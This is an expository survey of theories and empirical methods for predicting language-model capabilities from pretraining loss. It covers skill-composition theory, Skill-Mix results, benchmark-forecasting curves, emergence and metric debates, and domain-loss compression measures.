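Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, examine what a lower loss implies about a model's skills and its ability to combine them. They take it from scaling laws that loss falls as models grow, rather than modeling training. Their main conclusion is that when a model's reducible loss halves, the model should become about as good at using pairs of skills as it was at using single skills.

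### Text pieces, skills and questions

The theory divides text into pieces ranging from a paragraph to a few pages. A skill graph has skills on one side, text pieces on the other, and a line from each piece to every skill a reader needs to understand it. Arora and Goyal assume that each piece needs exactly k skills, drawn at random from a very long list. The theory doesn't require anyone to know what is on the list.

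Cloze questions, multiple-choice questions inserted into a piece of text, test whether the model understands the piece. Arora and Goyal borrow an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The question is who feared violence. Grammar allows either answer, but a human reader is certain it was the councilmen. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it reducible.

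Arora and Goyal link loss to skills by assuming that a model's average loss on the cloze questions closely tracks its reducible loss on ordinary text, for example to within a factor of 1.1. They prove that a small reducible loss guarantees few errors on certain artificial questions that ask which of two lists of words contains the next word. The link could be looser for more natural questions, because some reducible loss has little to do with understanding. For example, a model may misjudge how often an author prefers "big" to "large".

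A model's competence on a skill is the share of text pieces needing that skill on which it answers the questions correctly. Its competence on a tuple (a set of several skills) is the same share among pieces that need all of them. If the model makes a mistake on a piece that needs five skills, the mistake counts against all five skills and all ten pairs. Arora and Goyal call this conservative, since the model may be weak at only one of the five. This way of counting lets them avoid defining what a skill is or what it means to combine two.

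This way of counting also guarantees part of the result. If a model makes mistakes on 10% of the pieces, its average error rate is 10% for both single skills and pairs, because each mistake counts against both. The theory tests each skill only in text that needs other skills too, so pairs look no harder than single skills on average.

### How a random graph spreads errors

The average could still hide large differences between skills. A model that makes mistakes on 10% of pieces might fail completely at 10% of skills and be perfect at the rest. Arora and Goyal's theorem limits how much the errors can concentrate in a few skills.

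Suppose that the text pieces far outnumber the skills and that all skills are equally common. Let θ be the fraction of pieces with mistakes. Then, almost certainly, at least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have error rates of at most βθ, whichever pieces the mistakes fall on, provided that

kθ × D > H(θ)

where β is greater than 1, αβ is less than 1, and

H(θ) = −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)

D = αβ ln β + (1 − αβ) ln((1 − αβ)/(1 − α))

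H(θ) measures how many ways there are to choose the pieces with mistakes, and D measures how unlikely any one choice is to concentrate its mistakes on a particular group of skills. The group contains a fraction α of all skills, so each line from a piece with a mistake reaches it with probability α. For the group to have β times the average error rate, a fraction αβ of these lines would have to reach it. This is extremely improbable because there are kθ such lines for every piece in the corpus. When kθD is greater than H(θ), the improbability outweighs the number of choices, so almost certainly no choice concentrates the mistakes that much.

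A model fails at a skill when it makes mistakes on many of the pieces that need it. Each of those pieces also needs k − 1 other randomly chosen skills, so the same mistakes slightly raise the error rates of many other skills. With θ = 10% and k = 8, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% of skills have error rates of 31% or less. With k = 16, the limit drops to 24%.

The guarantee is weak at realistic losses. Arora and Goyal count a piece as a mistake if the total loss on its questions is at least 0.5, so if the average loss is δ, the fraction θ of pieces with mistakes is at most 2δ. If δ equals Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.16 nats per token, θ could be as high as 0.32. With eight skills per piece, the theorem then guarantees only that 80% of skills have error rates below about 82%. With the original Chinchilla constants, which give 0.25 nats, it guarantees nothing for that share of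 skills. The theorem is more useful for comparing a model with its successor than for estimating how good either one is.

### Slingshot generalization

In Arora and Goyal's theory, if the reducible loss falls from δ to δ/t, the guarantee for tuples of t skills becomes the same as the earlier guarantee for single skills. This holds for t up to k, the number of skills that one piece of text requires.

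To prove it, they join text pieces at random into bundles of t. A bundle counts as wrong if any piece in it is wrong, so bundles are up to t times as likely to be wrong as single pieces. This cancels the t-fold fall in loss. Each bundle needs t × k skills, which they treat as k random tuples of t skills each. The calculation is then the same as before, with tuples in place of skills.

Each halving of the reducible loss therefore doubles the size of the skill combinations the guarantee covers, from single skills to pairs, then to sets of four and eight. Arora and Goyal call this slingshot generalization because the model seems to become competent at more than standard theories of learning would allow. The guarantees are lower bounds, so real models could improve faster.

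Arora and Goyal estimate from the published Chinchilla exponents that halving the reducible loss takes ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, or 100 times the compute. With the refitted constants, increasing both about sevenfold is enough, which takes roughly 50 times the compute. Going from single skills to sets of eight would thus take between 100,000 and a million times the compute.

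### More combinations than sentences

A set of 1,000 skills contains 499,500 pairs, about 41 billion sets of four and about 8 × 10^12 sets of five. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) estimates that RedPajama, an open training dataset, contains at most 50 billion sentences, so there are at least 165 sets of five for every sentence. If each short text shows only one such set, a model competent at even 10% of the sets must be able to use combinations it never saw in training.

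The argument works only for short texts. A passage that needs 20 skills contains 15,504 sets of five, and 5 billion such passages could in principle contain every set several times. Whether a combination is new therefore depends on how many skills an ordinary passage of a given length needs, which nobody can measure without a list of skills.

Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024) presented the theory as evidence that the largest models are more than "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper co-authored by the linguist Emily Bender. The dispute matters for safety. Arora and Goyal note that people who play down the risk of new behaviours argue that everything a model does was already somewhere in its training text. If models can combine skills in new ways, a developer who removed every text showing a dangerous combination could still produce a model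 capable of it.

### Skill-Mix

Yu and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, designed a test of whether models can do this. They chose 101 language skills that have Wikipedia entries, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. Each question gives the model k random skills and a random topic, and the model must write at most k − 1 sentences on that topic using all the skills. The prompt defines each skill and gives an example, and the model may revise its answer once. To get full marks, the text must use every skill, stay on topic, keep to the length limit and make sense. The researchers needed more than seven minutes per question when they tried the four-skill version themselves.

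The scores below date from October 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. They show how often each model's best of three attempts earned full marks from GPT-4, the grader. Yu and colleagues tested every model on the versions with up to four skills, and beyond that stopped testing a model once its score fell below 5%.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
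| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Larger models combined more skills, as the theory predicts, but the scores can't confirm that halving the loss doubles the number of skills, because the test measures writing and the theory covers only understanding text. All-or-nothing marking also explains much of the fall in scores as the number of skills rises. GPT-4 earned 96% of the points for individual skills in the two-skill version and 84% in the six-skill version. If it had an independent 84% chance on each of six skills, it would get all six right 35% of the time, close to its actual score of 29%. This resembles the multiplicative scores in the toy experiments with coloured shapes.

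To estimate how many of GPT-4's combinations were new, Yu and colleagues made the test harder. They removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the answer mentioned its name. GPT-4 then earned full marks on 12% of the five-skill combinations and 8% of the six-skill ones. The remaining skills had an average frequency of at most 1.44%, and the topics one of at most 0.22%. If skills occur independently, the expected number of times that a given set of five appears with a given topic in 50 billion sentences is at most

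0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

So at most 7% of the five-skill combinations were in the corpus. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, which means at least 5 percentage points came from combinations that were not in the corpus. At most 0.1% of the six-skill combinations were in the corpus, so nearly all of GPT-4's successes there were on new ones.

Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, and used RedPajama as a stand-in for GPT-4's secret training data. In the talk *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora assumes a training set of about 10 trillion, presumably tokens. At 25 tokens per sentence, that is 400 billion sentences, eight times the estimate for RedPajama. The limit for five skills then rises to 54%, so all of GPT-4's successes could have been in the corpus. For six skills the limit is still only 0.8%, and GPT-4 scored 8%, so the six-skill result is much better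 evidence of novelty than the five-skill result.

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) later improved scores without further scaling. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, they fine-tuned small models on 13,957 texts in which GPT-4 had successfully used one, two or three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. They then tested the models on combinations of other skills, such as logic and common sense, which had appeared only singly in the fine-tuning texts. The share of answers that earned full marks for combining three of these skills rose from 4% to 37% for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and from 8% to 49% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. For four skills, LLaMA's share rose from 1% to 9%, although no fine-tuning text had combined more than three.

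Training LLaMA on the single-skill texts alone raised its score on one skill from 46% to 87%, but raised its score on three skills only to 5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice in combining skills. Zhao and colleagues point out that Arora and Goyal's theory does not cover these results. So a forecaster cannot infer from pretraining loss alone how many skills a model can combine, because training on a few thousand examples can produce gains that would otherwise seem to require a much larger model.

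### Adding a learning process to the graph

*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) keeps the graph but adds a simple account of learning. An abstract learner goes through the texts repeatedly and can learn a skill from a text only if it already knows every other skill in that text. If one text needs only skill A and another needs A and B, the learner learns A from the first text and can then learn B from the second.

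The learner fails to understand most new texts until the number of training texts per skill reaches a threshold, and then its error rate drops sharply. The threshold is about one text per skill if texts need three skills on average, about 1.5 if they need four, and about 2.5 if they need five. Near the threshold, each skill the learner acquires makes other texts usable, and it learns more skills from those texts.

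These figures conflict with Arora and Goyal's conclusion that text needing more skills is better for learning. Arora and Goyal compare texts at the same loss, whereas Liao, Chang and Hong derive how much the learner can learn. Complex text could therefore spread errors more evenly while also making the loss harder to reduce.

Liao and colleagues also study which skills the learner can associate. They link two learned skills if the same text needs both, and ask when these links form a giant component, the large connected cluster of percolation theory. If c is the average number of skills per text, R the number of texts per skill and ζ the share of skills learned, the condition is

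c² × R × ζ > 1

With five skills per text, the giant component forms at the same threshold at which the learner acquires most individual skills. With an average of one skill per text, the learner acquires individual skills gradually, but the giant component does not form until there are about 1.5 texts per skill, so a model could acquire many skills before it can connect them.

In another version, each specialist skill requires several basic ones, so specialist text teaches little until the amount of basic text passes its own threshold. In the main model, every skill is equally common and the learner can pick up a skill from a single text, so the thresholds are far too low for real networks. The unequal skill frequencies in real text would probably also make the thresholds less sharp.

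Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, use a similar process but add levels of skill. The model learns concepts from text, up to a limit proportional to its number of parameters. It then acquires skills from these concepts, and each advanced skill also requires skills from the level below. From this they derive the Chinchilla rule that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, which Arora and Goyal had assumed.

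Two skills at the same level become linked once they have occurred together often enough in training. Nayak and Varshney assume that a model can combine any two skills joined by a chain of links, so if it has seen A with B and B with C, it can combine A with C. In a random graph where each skill has an average of z links, the share γ of skills in the giant component satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−zγ)

The only solution is zero until z passes 1. Accuracy on a task that needs m skills is at least γ^m. For five skills, this bound is about 7% when z is 1.5, 32% when z is 2 and 74% when z is 3. Accuracy therefore rises quickly once an average skill has more than one link. This result depends heavily on the assumption about chains, which is doubtful as a general rule. For example, someone who can write a funny eulogy and a eulogy in legal language can't necessarily write a funny contract.

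Accuracy rises in steps if a benchmark draws on skills from widely separated levels. In an example for which Nayak and Varshney chose the skill levels by hand, 40% of the benchmark needs fairly basic skills, 40% needs skills somewhat above the middle of the hierarchy, and 20% needs skills near the top. The score climbs, stays flat while the model grows, and climbs again. A plateau in a benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a capability has stopped improving, but the curve alone can't show whether another rise is coming.

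### Skills without names

Arora and Goyal's guarantee covers most skills but doesn't identify which ones. With 10,000 equally common skills and α = 20%, as many as 2,000 could be exceptions. When frequencies differ, the theorem weights each skill by how often text requires it, so common skills tend to improve first and many rare ones could all be exceptions. Like the kernel theories, this one would make the same predictions if we swapped the labels "chemistry" and "baseball" on two equally common skills.

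The theory also assumes that skills are assigned to text at random, which is unrealistic. Chemistry papers tend to need the same skills, so a model could make most of its mistakes on them and fail at that whole group of skills. Arora and Goyal therefore divide the corpus into clusters, such as news, science and code, and apply the theorem within each. A forecaster would then need the loss for each cluster, and Arora and Goyal acknowledge that their theory cannot predict how quickly that loss falls.

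They consider the theory's simplicity an advantage. They aim to explain composition in general, and a theory that needed a list of skills would be only as good as the list. The theory also shows which kinds of emergence should not surprise anyone, so researchers can concentrate on behaviour that simple statistics don't explain. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an explanation. But as Liu, Sun and colleagues point out, neither it nor the quantization model specifies what the building blocks are.

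Suppose a dangerous task needs eight skills, all of which an expert can name. A developer could test the current model on each skill and, if it did well, conclude that a model with an eighth of the reducible loss should do about as well on most sets of eight skills. But the developer could not tell from the theory whether the dangerous set is one of them.

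## Predicting benchmark scores from pretraining loss

A developer can forecast a model's score on a chosen test without listing skills. Most such forecasts take two steps, predicting loss from compute and then the score from loss. The developer trains a series of small models, fits one curve for each step, and extends both curves to the size of the planned model.

### Two curves

For the step from compute C to loss L, developers usually fit a power law:

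L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

L can be the ordinary pretraining loss, but many forecasters use the loss on the test's correct answers, measured with the question as context. For the step from loss to score S, they usually fit a sigmoid:

S(L) = g + (m − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here g is the score from guessing, m is the highest score the curve can reach, and L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and m. The constant k sets how steeply the score rises.

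Suppose a test has four options per question, so g is 25%, and suppose m is 100% and k is 10. Near L₀, an error of 0.02 nats in the forecast loss changes the forecast score by almost 4 percentage points. A model whose loss is half a nat above L₀ scores 25.5%. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a guesser's score by about 1.4 points, so the developer couldn't distinguish this model from one that guesses. If all the small models are in this flat region, the developer can learn almost nothing about L₀ or k from their scores and can't predict when the score will rise.

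Errors in the loss forecast also grow as it extrapolates further from the data. In a 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues fitted the power law to separate samples of their small runs. The fits agreed well near the data but gave very different values for the constant c, which matters more as the model grows.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI published an early forecast of this kind in 2023, although it went directly from compute to the score. HumanEval is a test in which a model writes short Python functions. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the models' pass rates p approximately followed

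−mean(ln p) = A × C^(−r)

where the mean is over problems. Averaging logarithms gives great weight to problems that a model rarely solves. If a model passes one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, its ordinary average is 26%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of only 10%. Progress from 2% to 4% on the harder problem therefore counts as much as progress from 50% to 100% on the easier one, and small models make a lot of progress of that kind.

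OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training ended, using only information available before training began. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one shown in the report, and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

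This was a real forecast of a useful skill, but the method only works on problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts. That excludes the problems a new model might be the first to solve, which matter most when forecasting dangerous capabilities.

The same report gives an example of a trend that reversed, on a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a woman has a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50. The bet is worth $85 on average, so she was right to take it even if she lost. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that in all the worked examples in the prompt, people win good bets and lose bad ones, but in the test questions the outcome and the expected value disagree. A model that judges bets by their outcomes would therefore get every test question wrong, even though its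 method fits all the examples.

Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task, but GPT-4 did well. A plausible explanation is that the smallest models answered at random, larger ones used the shortcut, and GPT-4 computed the expected value. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted an even worse score for GPT-4, and no sigmoid can fit a score that falls and then rises.

Meta used a two-step method to forecast how its largest Llama 3 model, which had 405 billion parameters and used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would score on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Meta first fitted a linear relation between training compute and the loss on the correct answers, then fitted a sigmoid from this loss to accuracy. The small models in the first fit used at most 10^22 FLOP, so the forecast covered a 3,800-fold increase in compute. It was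 only slightly below the final score.

However, Meta fitted the sigmoid to both the small models and the older Llama 2 family, which had used much more compute and could already answer many of the questions. Only the loss had to be extrapolated from the small runs alone. For a test that no existing model can do, there would be no such data from larger models to show where the curve rises. ARC Challenge was also easy for the best models by then, since GPT-4 had scored 96.3% on it the year before.

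### Averages, ladders and thresholds

Academic groups have tested similar forecasts on many more tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They related the validation loss L to the average error over a set of tasks:

error = ε − h × e^(−γL)

They used this formula to predict the average error of their two largest runs from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. The formula is closely related to the sigmoid. When the loss is far above L₀, the 1 in the sigmoid's denominator is negligible, so the score rises exponentially as the loss falls. The two curves diverge only as the score approaches the halfway point, where the exponential keeps accelerating and the sigmoid starts to level off.

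A forecaster with data only from weak models therefore can't tell which curve is right, but the choice affects how accurate the forecast turns out to be. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates ARC Challenge accuracy during the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The typical error was 13 percentage points for the exponential and 7 for the sigmoid. A fit that replaced loss with a proxy metric had an error of 2 points.

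An average can also be predictable when its parts are not, because higher-than-expected scores on some tasks offset lower-than-expected scores on others. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues therefore forecast scores one task at a time. They trained a "ladder" of small models using about 1% of the compute of their targets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predictions for both models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, and these were often tasks on which scores fluctuated between checkpoints. An error of 7 points would be acceptable for many business decisions, but it could easily be as large as the gap between guessing and the first sign of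 ability.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same text and found that models with the same loss had about the same benchmark scores. On MMLU and grade-school maths problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats and then began to improve. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer, because the same model would have a different loss on other text or with other tokens.

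If a developer knew the loss at which a skill appears, a scaling law would give the compute needed to reach it. But the only known way to find this threshold is to observe models that have crossed it, and a small error in the threshold causes a large error in the compute estimate. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the reducible loss of compute-optimal models falls as C^(−0.18), where C is training compute. If a skill appears when the reducible loss reaches 0.10 nats, an error of 0.02 nats in that threshold changes the compute estimate by a factor of about 3.

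### All-or-nothing scores

Some researchers argue that many of these thresholds come from the way tests are scored. Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with a probability of 0.90, independently of the others, its chance of an exact match is 0.90^50, or 0.5%. Raising the probability per token to 0.99, a tenfold fall in the error rate, raises that chance to 60%.

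The exact-match probability is also e^(−50ℓ), where ℓ is the loss per token on the correct answer. The table shows the results if ℓ starts at 0.90 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Relative compute | Probability of each token | Probability of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 95% | 7% |
| 100 | 97% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 72% |

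On a test of 200 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second would get about one answer right. The score curve would look like emergence, although the loss per token followed a power law throughout.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the sharp jumps became smooth improvements. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade, and they produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing harsh metrics. Their explanation fits the earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that the loss on correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores had not improved.

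The argument implies that forecasters can predict the smooth quantity and convert it into the score they care about. The jump in the score still matters, because a program with one wrong token in ten usually doesn't run. A user would therefore notice little difference between the first two models in the table and a very large one between the second and the fifth.

Some jumps remain even with a gentler metric. Du and colleagues found their loss thresholds with continuous metrics as well as with accuracy. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, training runs with different random seeds fell into separate groups of successes and failures, which a lack of partial credit can't explain. Lourie and colleagues conclude that carefully chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it. Exact-match scoring probably explains many of the jumps on tests with long answers, but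 it can't explain those on multiple-choice tests, where the model picks a single option.

### Why wrong answers matter in multiple-choice tests

In multiple-choice tests, accuracy can change even when the probability a model gives the right answer follows a steady trend. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.20 and the three wrong ones 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, with the rest going to text that isn't an option. The model answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 0.30 but the best wrong option 0.40. Its loss on the correct answer is 1.20 nats, down from the small model's 1.61, but it gets the question wrong.

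*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models assign to the wrong options. To calculate accuracy, an evaluator takes the log-probability of the correct answer, compares its probability with those of the other listed options, and records only whether it was the highest. Each step weakens the score's correlation with compute, because the comparison depends on a few specific wrong answers whose probabilities the loss on the correct answer doesn't measure.

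Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting, for each question, how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale. Larger models assign more probability to some wrong options. This is the usual explanation for tasks such as Hindsight Neglect, where a larger and more confident model can choose the tempting wrong answer more consistently.

A developer could avoid the problem by forecasting the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy, which is reasonable when comparing training recipes. But a person who asks a model for advice usually gets its most likely answer, so the ranking of the options affects what the model does.

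### The 39% figure

Successful forecasts are more likely to become well known than failed ones, so it helps to count both. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted scores on the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data against a transformed validation loss. The score improved along a fairly straight line on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy to fit, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

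They also show that the choice of validation text can reverse a conclusion. Gadre and colleagues had trained models on RedPajama and on C4, a collection of web text. When loss was measured on C4 text, the RedPajama models reached good scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, at a higher loss than the C4 models did. The order reversed when loss was measured on computer code. Neither text is obviously the right one to use, so two careful forecasters could fit the same models and disagree about which training data is better for the task.

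Small differences in set-up can also affect whether scores follow a trend. For ten tasks, Lourie, Hu and Cho compared these results with those of a second group's models, which had 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, the score changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in the other. The first group used fewer answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's models showed no trend, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range.

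The BoolQ case suggests that 39% may be too pessimistic, since some tasks without a trend would show one in a wider range of models. Lourie, Hu and Cho also count a flat curve followed by a steep rise as a failure, although a sigmoid might fit it. On the other hand, they classified each task after seeing all the results, whereas a forecaster sees only the small models and has to decide in advance whether a task is predictable. They describe their finding as true of current practice and think that better techniques may overcome the difficulties.

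### Same data, same loss

Another set of experiments makes the link between loss and capability look much stronger. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints from models that differed in size, architecture, tokenizer, training settings and training data. They measured each model's loss on ordinary text and its loss on the correct answers to tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag. The two were related by a shifted power law:

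L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data can reach on the text and on the test.

When the team changed the model's size, context length or optimiser settings but kept the training data the same, the models stayed on almost the same curve. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, an architecture that processes text in a very different way, had little effect. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one dataset shifted it slightly.

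Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should also have about the same loss on a test's correct answers, but this does not necessarily mean they have the same capabilities. One Mamba model never did better than chance on ARC Challenge, even though its loss on the correct answers followed the power law as well as it did on other tests. This can happen for the same reasons that multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict.

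Lourie and colleagues reconcile the two sets of results. In their account, the training data determines a curve that relates loss to capability, the loss determines a model's position on that curve, and the scaling law determines the resources needed to reach that position. The curve may bend, drop or jump, so nobody can reliably predict the rest from the part that small models cover. But all models trained on the same data follow the same curve, whatever their architecture. The 39% figure describes how often the curve has a simple shape, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues show that models share the curve.

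They checked this with small models of up to 268 million parameters on six multiple-choice tests. For each test, models of different sizes and designs followed a common, sometimes noisy, trend. Models this small score close to chance on hard tests such as MMLU, so they can easily agree there, and the evidence is better for easy tests. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that even models with the same data and loss can differ near the scale at which a skill first appears.

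The reconciliation helps developers who want a better architecture. If one design reaches every level of loss with less compute than another, it also reaches every capability with less compute, even if nobody knows what those capabilities will be.

However, developers can't realistically keep the data fixed from one generation of models to the next. For Llama 3, Meta tried many mixtures, training several small models on each to predict how a large model trained on it would perform. It settled on about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Changing the mixture changes the curve, so a developer has to train new small models to trace it.

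Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, measured the effect of the data mixture directly by training two series of models with the same architecture and text sources, changing only the proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Existing open models with the same average loss on test questions also scored differently on MMLU and BBH.

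One way to make loss more comparable between models with different training data is to give each token its own weight, so that tokens that reveal a particular ability count for more. An algorithm chooses the weights that best predict the scores of existing models, using only 550 example texts. On six benchmarks, the squared error of the predictions was on the order of 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of about 3 percentage points. But the weights are fitted to models with known scores on the benchmark, so the method can't identify which tokens matter for an ability that no model has shown.

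### Looking for early signs

When small models score zero, a forecaster can try to measure their performance more finely. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method that samples answers from a model until one passes. A model with a pass rate of p needs 1/p attempts on average, so the number of attempts gives an estimate of p. The smallest model in the table above would need about 38,000 attempts per question, but its score would no longer look like zero.

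With these measurements, Hu and colleagues found a regular scaling law for task performance and used it to forecast the coding score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it. The forecast differed from the result by 0.05%. On some tasks, performance rose faster than their standard law allowed, so finer measurement doesn't make performance easy to extrapolate on every task.

Repeated sampling requires fast, reliable marking. It works for programs because a computer can run 38,000 of them, but an expert can't check that many plans for a chemical synthesis. The method is also useless for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options will be right after about four attempts. And if 10,000 attempts all fail, the developer knows only that the pass rate is probably below about 0.03%, not how close the model is to succeeding.

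In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) changed the small models instead of the measurement. Fine-tuning on a task makes the skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, so they fine-tuned small models on different amounts of task data and recorded how far each amount moved the point at which scores rose above chance. They then fitted a curve to these shifts and extended it back to models with no fine-tuning.

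Meta's results with Llama 3 fit the same observation. Adding training examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, near the end of pretraining improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 24%. It made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model, which could already solve such problems without the examples.

Snell and colleagues tested their method on four benchmarks whose emergence was already known. In some cases, they could predict whether a skill would emerge in models trained with up to four times the compute of the models they used. That range is smaller than the gap between the largest GPT-3 model, which could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and PaLM, which could and used about eight times as much compute. The method also requires correct examples for fine-tuning, so a developer worried about a dangerous skill would have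 to collect expert demonstrations of it and teach it to small models.

The more recent *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a small transformer, rather than a chosen formula, to forecast the scores of other language models. Its training data came from 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. For a new run, the transformer receives the task scores so far and the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens in a sample of text, then forecasts the remaining scores.

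The learned predictor's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve fitted to each task. The logistic curve had the advantage of using the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to estimate. On MMLU, the learned predictor's error was 2.0 points. The logistic curve's was 3.6, hardly better than the 3.9 from always predicting the average score in the training data. The learned predictor also did well on 13 tasks that the researchers had left out of its training, and about 78% of actual scores fell within its 80% prediction intervals.

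The researchers attribute about 90% of the improvement over the logistic curve to the more flexible model and the history of task scores, and the remaining 10% to the token probabilities. Adding average loss didn't help, so it seems to contribute little once a forecaster has the score history.

Low errors are also easier to achieve when scores don't change much, as with small models on hard tests. The largest model evaluated had 12 billion parameters, and all the tasks involved classification, so the results don't show how well the method would predict whether a much larger model can write a working program.

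Timing is a more serious limitation for a regulator, because the forecast can't be made until the first 20% of the run is complete. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than half the compute Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. A developer could use such a forecast to stop a run early, but not to decide whether to start it.

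## Loss on domain text as a measure of domain capability

Predicting loss is the step that works best in capability forecasting, so a forecaster who needs an answer before the run starts can predict domain loss, the loss on text from one field. If the concern is virology, the forecaster could collect virology papers that the model won't train on and measure small models' loss on them. They could then extrapolate that loss to the planned model and estimate how good it should be at virology. The same method could work for code or mathematics. Measuring one field at a time also makes improvements in a rare skill easier to see, since they hardly change the general loss.

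### Bits per character

Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, so loss per token can't rank models from different developers. Take a passage of 1,000 characters. Model A divides it into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 2.0 nats per token. Model B divides it into 200 tokens and has an average loss of 2.4. B looks worse, but its total loss on the passage is 480 nats and A's is 500, so B predicted the passage better. Dividing the total by the number of characters makes the two comparable:

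bits per character = (loss per token in nats / ln 2) × (tokens / characters)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits, giving 0.72 bits per character for A and 0.69 for B. A computer could use the model's probabilities to compress the text to this many bits per character, so researchers often call the figure a measure of compression.

### Thirty-one models on a straight line

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether loss on domain text predicts ability in that domain. They compared 31 open models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area they collected roughly 100 million characters of text (web pages, Python code or mathematics papers), recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. Average benchmark scores fell almost in a straight line as loss,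 measured in bits per character, rose. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line, and the line's typical error was about 3 percentage points.

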